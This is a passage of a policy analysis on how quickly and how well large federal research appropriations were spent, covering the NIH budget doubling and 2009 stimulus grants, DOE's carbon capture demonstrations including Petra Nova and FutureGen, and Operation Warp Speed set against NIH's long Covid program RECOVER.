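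Later studies disagree about how much this matters. In *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* (2008), Wolff and Reinthaler compared 17 OECD countries and found that subsidies raised companies' research spending by about 20% more than they raised research employment. They took the gap as a sign of higher wages. In *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (2012), Lokshin and Mohnen used records of individual Dutch firms from 1997 to 2004. They found that when the share of a researcher's wage covered by a tax incentive rose by 10%, the wage rose by about 2%, and slightly more in the long run.

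On the other side, Thomson and Jensen (2010), in *The Effects of Public Subsidies on R&D Employment*, avoided the problem of prices by counting researchers instead of dollars. They objected that Wolff and Reinthaler had left out tax incentives, and that the gap they found might mean firms were buying more equipment. The published version (Thomson and Jensen 2013), which covers 25 countries, found that tax incentives raised research employment by at least as much as earlier studies had found they raised research spending. It found no evidence that wage inflation had seriously distorted those studies. None of this work can show whether better-paid researchers were also better researchers, in which case some of the "inflation" paid for higher quality.

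These later studies all concern research in companies, but we can make a rough check for NIH. During the doubling, its budget grew by 76% after adjusting for consumer prices and by 66% after adjusting for the prices of biomedical research. Research prices therefore rose about 6% more than consumer prices over five years. The surge in funding probably did not cause all of that gap, because biomedical research prices usually rise faster than other prices. Even if it did, higher prices used up only a small part of the new money.

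Immigration probably helps explain why. Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad, and about half of the foreign-born ones had earned their doctorates outside the United States. NIH could draw on a world supply of trained biologists. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, warned that spending programs may achieve little if governments ignore where the scientists will come from. A specialty with only a few hundred qualified people worldwide could not solve a shortage of researchers by recruiting overseas.

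### What the research produced

The doubling had surprisingly little visible effect on simple counts of scientific papers. The number of biomedical publications from US laboratories grew at about the same rate after 1999 as before. Biology and medicine did not increase their share of American scientific articles between 1995 and 2005, although their share of the country's basic research funding rose.

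Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used a better design. They compared scientists whose applications to NIH between 1980 and 2000 had just succeeded with scientists whose applications had just failed. The two groups should have been nearly alike except for the grant. In the version published in 2011, a grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Many of the scientists who narrowly missed presumably found other money and carried on, so $1.7 million of research probably yields more than one paper. The result suggests that money added to a well-supplied field will partly replace money from other sources.

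Publication counts ignore quality, however, and nobody can observe what American biology would have produced without the doubling. The evidence from company patents looks more favorable. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) used a quirk in how NIH awards grants. Panels score the applications, but each institute funds its own list from the top until its budget runs out, so an application can succeed at one institute with a score that would have failed at another. Some areas of research got more money than others by this accident, and the team traced the resulting papers to patents held by drug and biotechnology companies. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.7 additional patents. This is fairly direct evidence of what extra money buys, because the grants in question were near the cutoff.

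Other studies trace links between NIH funding and patents or drugs without showing cause. Danielle Li, Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat reported in 2017 that about 10% of NIH grants over 27 years had led directly to a patent, while 30% had produced an article that a later patent cited. A 2018 study led by Ekaterina Cleary linked NIH-funded research to all 210 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2016. Most of that research was on the drugs' biological targets rather than the drugs themselves. The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because NIH is so large that it would be odd if any drug had no connection to its work.

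*Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors more such funding, collects evidence that public research leads companies to do more research of their own. In one study it cites, each additional dollar of public research led companies to spend another 27 cents. This is the opposite of the crowding out that Goolsbee described, but both can happen, because a discovery gives firms something to develop while the competition for scientists makes developing it more expensive. ITIF also quotes a review by the economists Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson, who found a "quite convincing case" for high returns to publicly funded life science.

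Estimates of the total return are higher still. Clancy's *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D* gives a calculation based on work by Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers. It divides long-run growth in income per person (1.8% a year) by the product of a 5% discount rate and the share of the economy devoted to achieving technological progress (6.5%), which gives about $5.50 of benefit for each dollar. The figure is an average over decades of all such spending, from the most productive dollars to the least, so a forecaster should not apply it to the last billion of a rushed increase.

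### The stimulus grants of 2009

President Obama signed the stimulus law on February 17, 2009, five months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The House had included $3.5 billion for NIH. Senator Arlen Specter, one of three Republican senators to vote for the law, won an amendment that added $6.5 billion. Other money for comparing medical treatments brought NIH's total to $10.4 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the stimulus added 33% to NIH's regular budget for 2009. About $8.2 billion was for research, and much of the rest was for buildings and equipment.

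The law required NIH to commit the money by September 30, 2010. On September 30, 2009, a little over seven months after the law passed, Obama announced that NIH had awarded about $5 billion, nearly half of the money, in more than 12,000 grants. NIH committed almost all of the rest by the deadline. BioShield, by comparison, took more than seven and a half years to commit about half of its money.

NIH managed this mainly by relying on reviews it had already completed. After years of falling success rates, it had a backlog of applications that reviewers had praised but that it could not afford to fund, and it now funded many of them. It also added money to existing grants so that laboratories could hire staff or buy equipment. Neither approach required a new competition. Most of the research also required no construction first, unlike the energy projects in the same law.

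NIH did hold a new competition for the Challenge Grants. In early March 2009 it invited proposals for two-year projects costing up to $1 million each and gave scientists until April 27 to apply. It expected to make at least 200 awards. More than 20,000 applications arrived, and NIH had to recruit thousands of extra reviewers. It funded about 840 applications, or about 4%. If each unsuccessful application took one scientist two weeks to write, together they took more than 700 years of working time. NIH did spend the money on schedule, but a funder that announces a large sum with a short deadline should expect a response on this scale wherever many researchers are short of money.

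The law was meant partly to create jobs, so recipients had to report every quarter how many full-time jobs the money paid for. These reports are a reasonable check on where the money went, but they can't show how many of the people in those jobs would otherwise have been out of work, since universities might have kept some of them on with other funds.

Two later studies compared research funded by stimulus grants with research funded by regular grants and reached different conclusions. Narasimhan Danthi and colleagues (2015) studied new R01 grants that NIH's heart, lung and blood institute made in 2009. The institute funded 458 from its regular budget and another 165, with worse review scores, only because of the stimulus. The stimulus grants were smaller (typically $1.03 million against $1.87 million) and shorter, and they produced fewer papers. Per dollar, however, their papers had about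 the same influence, measured by citations. Hyunwoo Park and colleagues (2015) studied NIH as a whole and found that regular projects produced more papers, and more influential ones, than stimulus projects.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether results are compared per project or per dollar. A project with half the money should produce less, so comparing whole projects puts the stimulus grants at a disadvantage. The comparison per dollar seems fairer, although it covers only one institute and leaves out the Challenge Grants. If it holds more widely, NIH could have absorbed several billion dollars more in 2009 without a clear fall in quality, because the plateau had left more good proposals unfunded than there had been in 1998.

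When the stimulus money ran out, many of the two-year projects ended at about the same time, and their leaders needed new grants to keep their staff. NIH's success rate for research project grants fell from 21% in fiscal year 2010 to 18% in 2011 and 17% in 2013. Cuts to NIH's regular budget also contributed to the fall. Congress cut that budget by 1% in 2011, and automatic spending cuts helped reduce it by another 5% in 2013. But everyone had known when the stimulus money would end, and researchers still had no regular funding ready to replace it.

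## Carbon capture plants under the 2009 stimulus

The stimulus law that funded NIH's grants also gave the Department of Energy (DOE) $3.4 billion for carbon capture and storage. Unlike NIH, DOE had no backlog of good proposals, and it had to find companies willing to build a type of plant that hardly anyone had run at full size.

Carbon capture means separating carbon dioxide (CO2) from the other gases that a power station or factory emits. In one common method, a liquid solvent absorbs the CO2 from the exhaust and releases it when heated. Operators then compress the CO2, move it by pipeline, and inject it deep underground, either into rock filled with salt water, where it is supposed to stay, or into an old oil field, where it also pushes out more oil. This takes a lot of energy and equipment, so a company has little reason to do it unless someone pays for the CO2 or penalizes its release.

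The recession determined the timing of the funding, which no accident had prompted. Congress wanted the money to create work quickly as well as to reduce emissions. *Recovery Act Funding for DOE Carbon Capture and Sequestration (CCS) Projects* (Folger, 2016) lists $1 billion for FutureGen, a showcase coal plant; $800 million for other coal plants; $1.52 billion for industrial sites; and $80 million for surveys, training and administration. DOE's regular budget for this work over the next six years came to about $2.3 billion.

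Like NIH, DOE had until September 30, 2010 to obligate its stimulus money. Nearly half of the 52 smaller awards that Folger lists date from that month. DOE signed awards for nearly all the money within 20 months of the law's passage. It could make payments until the account closed on September 30, 2015, but by then it had paid out only 57% of what it had awarded.

### Eleven projects and three plants

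GAO's *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2021) follows the eleven large demonstration projects that DOE selected.

| | Coal power | Industrial |
|---|---|---|
| Projects selected | 8 | 3 |
| Projects that received DOE money | 6 | 3 |
| DOE spending ($m) | 684 | 438 |
| Average estimated budget, public and private | over $1.4bn | about $360m |
| Plants completed | 1 | 2 |
| Plants running in October 2021 | 0 | 2 |

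One of the two industrial plants captures CO2 from hydrogen production in Texas, and the other captures it from an ethanol plant in Illinois. The coal plant, Petra Nova, is also in Texas. DOE spent a total of $1.1 billion on the eleven projects, including some money from its regular budget. Another $800 million of the stimulus went to smaller or less advanced projects, and about $1.4 billion went unspent.

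In 2011 DOE set a target of five commercial-scale plants by 2016. At the end of 2016, two of the eleven projects were running, and one of those, Petra Nova, had started two days before the year ended.

### Less than three months to negotiate

DOE can take up to a year to investigate an applicant and agree on terms. For the main coal program it allowed less than three months, because it wanted to start spending. Most applicants had not yet done detailed engineering, so DOE signed agreements with important conditions still unsettled. Its officials told GAO they had limited power to enforce such conditions after signing.

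The electric utility Southern Company won $295 million in December 2009 for a $665 million project in Alabama. It withdrew eleven weeks later, saying it had not had enough time to plan for such a commitment. FutureGen's successor, FutureGen 2.0, faced no competition because the energy secretary directed DOE to select it.

DOE was more cautious with the industrial projects than with the coal projects. It gave 13 industrial projects a little money for design work, then chose three of them for full funding, a procedure called down-selection. The same law funded both groups and set the same deadline, so the deadline alone didn't force DOE to skip this step for coal. Officials said they expected the coal plants to take longer to engineer and build, which left less time for choosing them.

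GAO recommended down-selection for any future program, but the better record of the industrial projects is only modest evidence for it. Those projects cost much less, their owners could more easily pay for them without borrowing, and they did not have to compete in electricity markets, so they would probably have done better than the coal projects under either procedure. The Kemper coal plant in Mississippi, which DOE had awarded $270 million under an earlier round, did not face the stimulus deadline but also ran into serious trouble. By early 2016 its total cost had risen from less than $3 billion to more than $6.6 billion.

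Southern Company's withdrawal did little harm because it came early enough for DOE to give the money to other projects. About $140 million went to two projects that never reached construction. Up to $154 million went to Petra Nova, the only coal plant completed, which got its award because Southern had withdrawn. When American Electric Power dropped its West Virginia project in July 2011, the deadline for new commitments had passed, and $130 million of stimulus money went unused.

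### Companies that could no longer justify their share

In the main coal program, companies had to pay at least half the cost of each phase. When they applied in 2009, many expected Congress to put a price on carbon emissions. The House passed a bill that year to cap emissions and create a market in permits, but the Senate never voted on it. Meanwhile, shale drilling made natural gas cheaper, which lowered electricity prices and made coal plants less profitable even without capture equipment.

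American Electric Power doubted that state regulators would let it recover the cost from its customers. DOE had planned to contribute $334 million but had spent only $17 million when the company left. Basin Electric, a North Dakota cooperative, withdrew before signing an agreement. It estimated that its project would cost about $500 million, while DOE's estimate was $387 million.

In these cases the cost-sharing rule protected the government. Companies with their own money at stake looked at the new prices and stopped.

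### Payments after missed milestones

DOE had a second protection. It divided each project into phases and limited its spending in each one until the company reached agreed milestones, such as signing up lenders. For four projects it overrode those limits:

| Project | Planned DOE spending ($m) | Actual DOE spending ($m) | Actual as % of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureGen 2.0 power plant | 39.8 | 116.7 | 293% |
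| FutureGen 2.0 pipeline and storage | 46.0 | 83.9 | 182% |
| Hydrogen Energy California | 75.0 | 153.4 | 205% |
| Summit Texas Clean Energy | 15.0 | 117.9 | 786% |
| Total | 175.8 | 471.8 | 268% |

The planned figures cover only the phases that each project reached. None of the four got as far as construction.

Summit, a proposed 400-megawatt plant in Texas, had the largest overrun. DOE recognized by 2012 that the company was struggling to find private financing. It cut the company's share of some early costs from 50% to 40% that year and to 20% in 2014. It also moved money forward from later phases 12 times. In April 2016 DOE's inspector general recommended suspending the payments, and DOE ended the agreement in August.

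According to GAO, senior DOE officials ordered these changes. They argued in a memo that, without a carbon price, companies would not proceed unless the government offered more, and that a larger public stake early on would reassure investors. This was reasonable to try once, but by the twelfth transfer DOE had good evidence that it wasn't working.

Project BioShield, by contrast, paid only on delivery, so it lost little when VaxGen failed. But a capture plant costs far more to build, and few companies would have accepted those terms when they could not raise even half the money.

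### FutureGen 2.0 and the closing date

President George W. Bush's administration announced the original FutureGen in 2003 as a new plant that would turn coal into gas, produce hydrogen and bury its CO2. DOE abandoned that design in 2008. The 2010 plan was to refit an old power station at Meredosia, Illinois, to burn coal in oxygen instead of air, so that the exhaust would be mostly CO2 and water vapor. A pipeline would carry the CO2 about 30 miles to a layer of salty rock. The project would cost $1.65 billion, with almost $1 billion coming from the stimulus.

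FutureGen needed a new type of federal permit to inject CO2 for permanent storage. The Environmental Protection Agency issued it in September 2014, four years after the award and about a year before the money expired. Illinois regulators had approved a 20-year plan for selling the plant's power in 2012, but competing electricity suppliers challenged the plan in a case that reached the state supreme court. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, filed a separate case over air pollution.

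Scientific American reported that the project still needed more than $600 million from outside the federal government. Lenders were wary while the lawsuits continued, and major construction could not begin without their loans. The approaching deadline made lending riskier, since a delay could leave a half-built plant without its main source of funds. A February report by the Congressional Research Service (2014) had already questioned whether FutureGen could spend its money in time.

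In 2013 the energy secretary agreed to cut the partner companies' share of the power plant's design costs from 20% to 1%, although DOE's own fossil energy office had warned that the schedule was very optimistic. The companies had refused to put in more of their own money until they had financing and had used up the stimulus funds. Those funds were about to expire, so DOE agreed to spend them first, which left very little of the companies' own money at risk.

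DOE ended its support for FutureGen in early 2015, after spending about $200 million. The remaining $795 million was more than half of all the unspent carbon capture money. Some senators considered extending the deadline, according to BloombergNEF's *FutureGen's Demise Shows Carbon Capture for Coal Faces Woes*. DOE documents suggest that with an extension, the department might have kept paying for some of the struggling projects. The deadline therefore limited DOE's losses in 2015, though it had also encouraged DOE to choose projects hastily in 2009.

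The September 2015 deadline for spending stimulus money was a poor fit for power plants. Of the three plants that companies completed, only the hydrogen project was running by then. Petra Nova was still under construction, but it had already spent all its stimulus money, which covered only a small part of its cost.

### Petra Nova's first three years

Petra Nova belonged to the US power company NRG and the Japanese oil company JX Nippon. It captured CO2 from part of the exhaust of a large coal unit near Houston and piped it 81 miles to an oil field. NRG had first proposed a plant a quarter of the size, but its models showed that it would capture too little CO2 to produce a worthwhile amount of oil. The larger plant cost about $1 billion, including work on the pipeline and the oil field, and DOE paid $195 million of that.

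From 2017 to 2019, the plant captured 92.4% of the CO2 in the exhaust it processed, slightly better than its 90% target, according to the owners' final report to DOE, Petra Nova Parish Holdings' *W.A. Parish Post-Combustion CO2 Capture and Sequestration Demonstration Project* (2020). The owners had planned to run the plant at 85% of capacity, but it captured 3.5 million metric tons, which works out to about 69% of capacity.

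Supporters and critics took very different figures from the same report. Clean Air Task Force's *Six key ways Petra Nova has shown that carbon capture works* (2020) describes the capture unit as highly reliable, with a forced outage rate of 9.5%. Hart Energy reported outages on 367 days. The 9.5% matches the 104 days out of 1,095 lost to faults in the capture equipment. The 367 days also include every other cause, including the coal unit, the oil field, planned maintenance and Hurricane Harvey, with partial outages counted as fractions of a day. The capture technology worked fairly well, but a buyer would care about the output of the whole system.

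The plant got its steam and power from a separate gas-fired unit that had no carbon capture. The owners' fuel figures imply that this unit released roughly 1,400 short tons of CO2 a day at full output, compared with the 5,200 the plant was designed to capture. Some of the unit's emissions should be attributed to the electricity it sold to the grid, which was more than half of its output on the two days the owners describe.

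The owners shut the plant in May 2020, when oil prices collapsed. NRG sold its half to JX Nippon for $3.6 million in 2022, and the plant restarted in September 2023, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *JX Nippon restarts Petra Nova carbon capture plant in Texas* (2023). GAO was therefore correct in 2021 when it counted no working coal plants, but the restart made that count out of date.

Petra Nova showed that the process works at commercial scale, which was the main thing DOE had paid for. It did much less to show that the process could pay for itself. In E&E News' *Petra Nova is closed* (2020), Rich Powell of ClearPath, a conservative energy group, said the plant had captured CO2 for about $55 to $60 a ton. That is close to DOE's grant divided by the tons captured, so it appears to leave out the private investment. Dividing the full $1 billion by the same tonnage gives about $280 a ton, not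 counting running costs or any income from oil. Both figures fall with each further year of operation.

### How much of the money was wasted

DOE told Folger that giving up unspent money did not make a project a failure. It also said its work with industry had lowered the cost of capture and stored more than 10 million metric tons of CO2. The coal industry's advisers argued the stimulus had been too small. Demonstrations are supposed to be risky. If every one succeeded, DOE would probably be paying for plants that companies would have built anyway.

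This is a good defense of the original choices, since DOE could not have known in 2009 that gas would stay cheap or that the Senate would not act on the carbon bill. It is less convincing for the payments made after 2011, because American Electric Power had by then drawn a conclusion from the same facts.

Critics can choose among several measures of the damage:

| Measure | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
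| Selected projects that never became plants | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| DOE spending on those projects | $501m of $1,122m | 45% |
| Stimulus awards unspent at the deadline | $1.40bn of $3.28bn | 43% |
| Spending above plan on the four terminated projects | $296m of $1,122m | 26% |

The record looks worst when judged by the number of failed projects, because two of the failures cost DOE nothing. The unspent $1.4 billion measures delay and lost opportunity, since taxpayers kept the money but got no plants. The extra $296 million comes closest to avoidable waste. DOE had set the original limits to cover finding out whether each project was viable, and it kept paying after the answer had become fairly clear. Even this figure is a rough measure of waste, because some of the later engineering work may have been useful to others.

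In 2021 Congress appropriated more than $2.5 billion for new carbon capture demonstrations. DOE said it would use down-selection and allow more time for negotiations, but in January 2025 GAO still listed both of its recommendations as open. GAO's *Decarbonization* (2024) found that the office handling nearly 70% of DOE's recent carbon capture research funding did not always follow guidance on reducing project risks.

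## Covid-19 vaccines and long Covid research

In 2009 the Department of Energy had to persuade companies to build plants that hardly anyone wanted. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had an easier task in 2020, because demand for a Covid-19 vaccine was worldwide and many companies were already trying to make one. Through Operation Warp Speed, HHS and the Defense Department backed six vaccine candidates. The FDA authorized the first of them nine months after Congress first provided money for the pandemic.

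In December 2020, Congress gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH) $1.15 billion to study long Covid, the symptoms that some people have for months or years after an infection. NIH's program, RECOVER, started its first treatment trials 31 months later.

### From the first money to the first contracts

The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on December 31, 2019. Congress passed the first Covid-19 supplemental appropriation 66 days later, on March 6, 2020. It provided about $7.8 billion, including $6.5 billion for HHS, according to the Congressional Research Service. KFF's *Global Funding Across U.S. COVID-19 Supplemental Funding Bills* lists three more such laws by April 24.

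Congress provided money before anyone had designed Operation Warp Speed, which HHS and the Defense Department announced on May 15, 2020. The supplemental laws for fiscal years 2020 and 2021 left officials a lot of discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Funding for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) counts over $50 billion in them for a broad range of medical products and capacity, most of it not tied to vaccines. At least $23.2 billion was for BARDA, the agency Congress had created in 2006 to pay for late-stage drug development.

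Before the launch, in March and April, HHS made development awards to Moderna, Sanofi and Janssen (part of Johnson & Johnson), including $430 million for Moderna. Large production contracts followed from July, each starting with an order for 100 million doses. The table draws mainly on GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021).

| Company | Technology | Production contract | First order ($bn) | Total obligated by March 14, 2021 ($bn) | First US authorization |
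|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | July 2020 | 1.95 | 6.0 | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | August 2020 | 1.2 | 5.3 | December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | August 2020 | 1.0 | 2.1 | February 27, 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | October 2020 | 1.2 | 1.6 | None |
| Novavax | Protein | July 2020 | 1.6 | 1.6 | July 13, 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | July 2020 | 1.8 | 2.2 | None |
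| Other suppliers | – | – | – | 1.5 | – |

The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) lists the value of each contract as of two weeks earlier, and some of its figures are quite different. It gives $5.9 billion for Moderna and about $1.5 billion for Janssen. It says AstraZeneca and Novavax only sold doses, but GAO says every company except Pfizer received some development money. GAO's account is probably more reliable, because its auditors read the contracts and checked them against the federal procurement database.

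Officials had obligated about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. By August 31, 2021, HHS had allocated $40.0 billion to vaccines and obligated $31.9 billion of it. If these counts cover roughly the same activities, officials had obligated half of the $40.0 billion about a year after the first law. That understates the program's speed, because Congress provided some of the money only in December 2020 and March 2021.

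### Six candidates and three technologies

All six vaccines train the immune system to recognize the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. The mRNA vaccines use tiny particles of fat to deliver genetic instructions for making the protein. Viral vector vaccines carry similar instructions inside a harmless, altered cold virus. Protein vaccines contain the spike protein itself, usually with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

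Officials chose two candidates of each type so that a problem with one technology would not make the whole program fail. Suppose each candidate has a 40% chance of success. If the six chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. If two vaccines of the same type always succeed or fail together, there are only three independent chances, and the probability falls to 78%. If all six used the same technology and nearly always succeeded or failed together, the probability would be little more than 40%.

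Vaccine candidates also had to be far enough along in development. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), officials wanted good early data, a large trial that could begin between July and November 2020, and a company able to make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. HHS had set no such standard of readiness when it ordered the anthrax vaccine from VaxGen in 2004.

Vaccine development usually takes ten years or more, partly because companies wait for the results of each stage before paying for the next. Under Warp Speed, companies overlapped the stages. Some ran animal studies alongside human trials or combined two phases of trials, and most began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccine worked. The government took on much of the risk that those doses would have to be thrown away. The companies still ran the large final trials, and GAO found that development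 generally followed traditional practices on a shorter schedule.

The speed also depended on older research. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its mRNA technology. Janssen reused the technology behind its Ebola vaccine, and Sanofi adapted a method from one of its flu vaccines. Through work on MERS, a related disease, scientists at NIH and several universities had learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape that best provokes immunity.

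### Two ways to pay

Pfizer agreed to a fixed price of $19.50 a dose, which the government would pay on delivery and only after the FDA authorized the vaccine. Similar terms under BioShield had protected the government when VaxGen failed. Pfizer could accept these terms because it had plenty of its own money. In exchange, it kept more independence and did not have to let federal officials into its plants to watch production.

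Moderna had never brought a product to market and needed cash earlier. The government paid it for reaching milestones, whether or not the FDA had authorized the vaccine. The price was $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if the FDA authorized the vaccine by January 31, 2021, which it did six weeks early. The government then had the option to buy up to 400 million more doses at $16.50 each. The other four companies also received milestone payments, and the government could end their agreements under certain conditions, usually by paying for work already done.

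About two-thirds of the roughly $13 billion obligated by the end of 2020 went through "other transaction agreements", which let an agency negotiate terms for each project instead of following the standard procurement rules. But these agreements gave the government few rights to the companies' existing inventions. Officials negotiated a right to have someone else make the vaccine if a company gave up, though not if it only had manufacturing trouble. Pfizer refused to grant even that right.

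### Late vaccines and ruined doses

By mid-March 2021, the government had obligated $5.4 billion to AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, more than a quarter of the total. None of them had an authorized vaccine in the United States until July 2022, when the FDA authorized Novavax's. AstraZeneca never won US authorization, though its vaccine was widely used abroad and the United States donated many of its doses. Sanofi's vaccine arrived in Europe in late 2022, too late to matter much. BARDA also lost $38 million on a vaccine outside Warp Speed that Merck dropped in January 2021.

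The two protein vaccines came last, although they used the only one of the three technologies with a long record in licensed vaccines. A program that backed only proven technology would have had no vaccine for Americans in the winter of 2020–21. Officials could not have known this in advance, which is a good argument for having paid for vaccines that turned out to be unnecessary.

Janssen's vaccine reached the public but was used much less than officials had planned. In April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use while they studied six cases of a rare, severe type of blood clot. Americans received fewer than 20 million doses.

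Janssen also had trouble with a supplier. Emergent BioSolutions, which had sold HHS the old anthrax vaccine after VaxGen's failure, made the main ingredient for both Janssen's and AstraZeneca's vaccines at a plant in Baltimore. In June 2020 HHS placed a $628 million order to expand and reserve capacity at Emergent, even though a Warp Speed official warned that month that the plant would need close monitoring. In March 2021 a Johnson & Johnson laboratory in the Netherlands found that material from AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of Janssen's ingredient from the plant, ruining enough for up to 15 million doses. The FDA halted production in April, and Emergent resumed it in July. House investigators reported in 2022 that quality problems at Emergent had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine ingredient.

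The government had spread its risk across technologies, but in the United States both viral vector vaccines depended on one plant. In mid-April 2021 GAO reported that Janssen expected to deliver 87 million doses by the end of May. By early June Janssen had delivered about 21 million. The mRNA vaccines were plentiful by then, so the shortfall did far less harm than it would have if those vaccines had failed.

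### Vaccinations and lives saved

HHS's fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* set a goal of 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The first doses were available a few weeks early, but reaching 300 million took longer. Companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of January.

Vaccination was slow at first. According to GAO data, the government had distributed 14.7 million doses by January 2, 2021, and health workers had given about 5.8 million of them, or 39%. State and local officials complained that they often did not know how many doses would arrive or when. By March 27, health workers had given 147.8 million of the 180.6 million doses distributed, or 82%. Late reporting probably explains part of the early gap, but officials had planned manufacturing better than vaccination.

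Estimates of the vaccines' benefit depend on what would have happened without them. A 2022 analysis for the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, compared the actual US epidemic with a simulated one without vaccines. It estimated that vaccination had prevented 3.2 million deaths and 18.5 million hospital admissions by November 2022, saving $1.15 trillion in medical costs. The real number is probably lower, because without vaccines people would have seen more deaths and kept away from one another for longer.

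Worldwide estimates vary even more. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million Covid deaths in their first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), who assumed a lower risk of death from infection and less protection from vaccines, estimated that they prevented about 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024.

None of these estimates measures the effect of Warp Speed itself. Pfizer developed its vaccine without Warp Speed's development money and might well have won authorization at about the same time anyway. The program did more for Moderna, and it gave every company a reason to build capacity early. A fair estimate would compare what happened with a world in which vaccines arrived somewhat later and in smaller quantities.

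The program looks cheap even under very cautious assumptions. If vaccination prevented only a fifth as many US deaths as the Commonwealth Fund analysis estimated, and Warp Speed deserves credit for a tenth of those, it prevented 64,000 deaths. The $31.9 billion obligated by August 2021 then works out to about $500,000 per death prevented. When US agencies assess regulations, they usually value preventing a death at around $10 million or more. Including later booster purchases would raise the cost, but not nearly enough to change the conclusion.

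### RECOVER's first 31 months

Congress provided $1.15 billion for long Covid research in a law enacted on December 27, 2020. NIH set up its RECOVER initiative in February 2021, and by September it had announced an award of about $470 million to build a large study population, with a target of 30,000 to 40,000 adults and children, according to The Scientist. NIH asked for proposals for treatment trials in 2022, with a May deadline, and the first trials began in July 2023. By then the agency had "almost fully obligated" the money, according to a budget it sent to Representative Anna Eshoo, which MuckRock's *‘Underwhelming:’ NIH trials fail to test meaningful long COVID treatments* made public.

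Measured by obligations, then, RECOVER was not especially slow. The September 2021 award alone equaled 41% of the appropriation, less than nine months after the law. NIH's public account does not break the obligations down by year, but the halfway point probably came between that award and June 2023. Patients were waiting for treatments, however, and most of the money went elsewhere. RECOVER's *Funding* page gives this breakdown:

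| Purpose | Amount ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical research studies, mostly observational | 763.7 | 66% |
| Clinical trials | 172.7 | 15% |
| Data, analysis and samples | 156.5 | 14% |
| Management and administration | 57.1 | 5% |

Observational studies follow people and record what happens to them without testing a treatment. The budget sent to Eshoo listed $537 million to set up and study groups of patients and $122 million to follow them in later years. Together these make up 57% of the appropriation, nearly four times the share for trials.

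NIH director Monica Bertagnolli said in early 2024 that nearly 90,000 people were taking part in the agency's long Covid research at more than 300 sites, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH to invest another $515M over 4 years for long COVID research*. That December, NIH (2024) described large studies with "more than 40,000 participants". The two figures presumably count different groups of studies, but both exceed the original target.

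### Patients' complaints and NIH's reply

Patients and outside researchers objected to the order of the work as well as its pace. David Putrino, who studies and treats long Covid at Mount Sinai in New York, told MuckRock that the money "has been largely wasted" and that RECOVER's findings had added little. Others complained that the trials included few drugs and relied on computer training and other behavioral treatments that many patients had already tried. They also worried about safety and measurement, because exertion makes many patients much worse a day or more later, and a trial that tests people only during a session could miss that harm.

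The Patient-Led Research Collaborative took a milder position in its *Long COVID FY25 Approps Recommendations for Consideration* (2024). It accepted that observational studies were useful for a new condition but asked Congress to press NIH for drug trials, which it called "urgently needed".

NIH replied that scientists and patients had reviewed the trial proposals at length. Bertagnolli told POZ that she understood the frustration, but that NIH had needed time to understand the condition and design trials that would give accurate results. This defense has some merit, because long Covid has no agreed blood test or scan and patients report a wide range of symptoms. The patient blog Health Rising pointed out that NIH also had little earlier work to build on, because it had spent almost nothing on illnesses that follow infections.

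Other funders had not moved quickly either. In 2023, only 12 of the 386 registered trials related to long Covid were recruiting patients to test drugs, according to an editorial in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*. Still, NIH could have run a few small drug trials while it was recruiting people for its observational studies, just as vaccine companies had overlapped stages of their work in 2020. Stanford University started a trial of the antiviral Paxlovid in 2022 and stopped it in June 2023, when early results showed no benefit. NIH's Paxlovid trial started the following month.

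It is much less clear that earlier trials would have found a treatment. RECOVER released its first trial results in 2025. In a trial of 328 people with memory and concentration problems, none of the treatments, which included computer training and mild electrical brain stimulation, did better than the comparison activities. An earlier start would have produced this result sooner and left more time to test other treatments.

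The observational work has produced some results. In 2023 the researchers proposed a way to identify long Covid using a score based on 12 symptoms, and other RECOVER-supported studies found that the virus can persist in tissue for months. By early 2026 outside scientists could use about 1.4 million biological samples, according to RECOVER. These may eventually help researchers find a treatment, but a patient would reasonably say that this was not what Congress had promised.

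NIH partly accepted the criticism. It added $515 million in February 2024 and another $147 million that December, to spend through fiscal year 2029. NIH set aside about $300 million of this for new trials, according to Bertagnolli's *Researching COVID to Enhance Recovery (RECOVER)* (2024). That is about 45% of the new money, three times the trials' share of the original appropriation. NIH moved the new trials to NIAID, its infectious disease institute, and asked the public for ideas, receiving more than 300 by mid-November 2024, according to The Sick Times' *NIH announces $147 million in additional Long COVID research funding* (2024). RECOVER planned to begin recruiting for additional trials in 2026, about two years after NIH announced the first new funding.

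### Buying a product and funding open-ended research

Warp Speed received far more money than RECOVER, but that difference doesn't explain why NIH took 31 months to start a treatment trial. Moderna and Pfizer began final-stage trials of their vaccines in July 2020, less than five months after the first appropriation.

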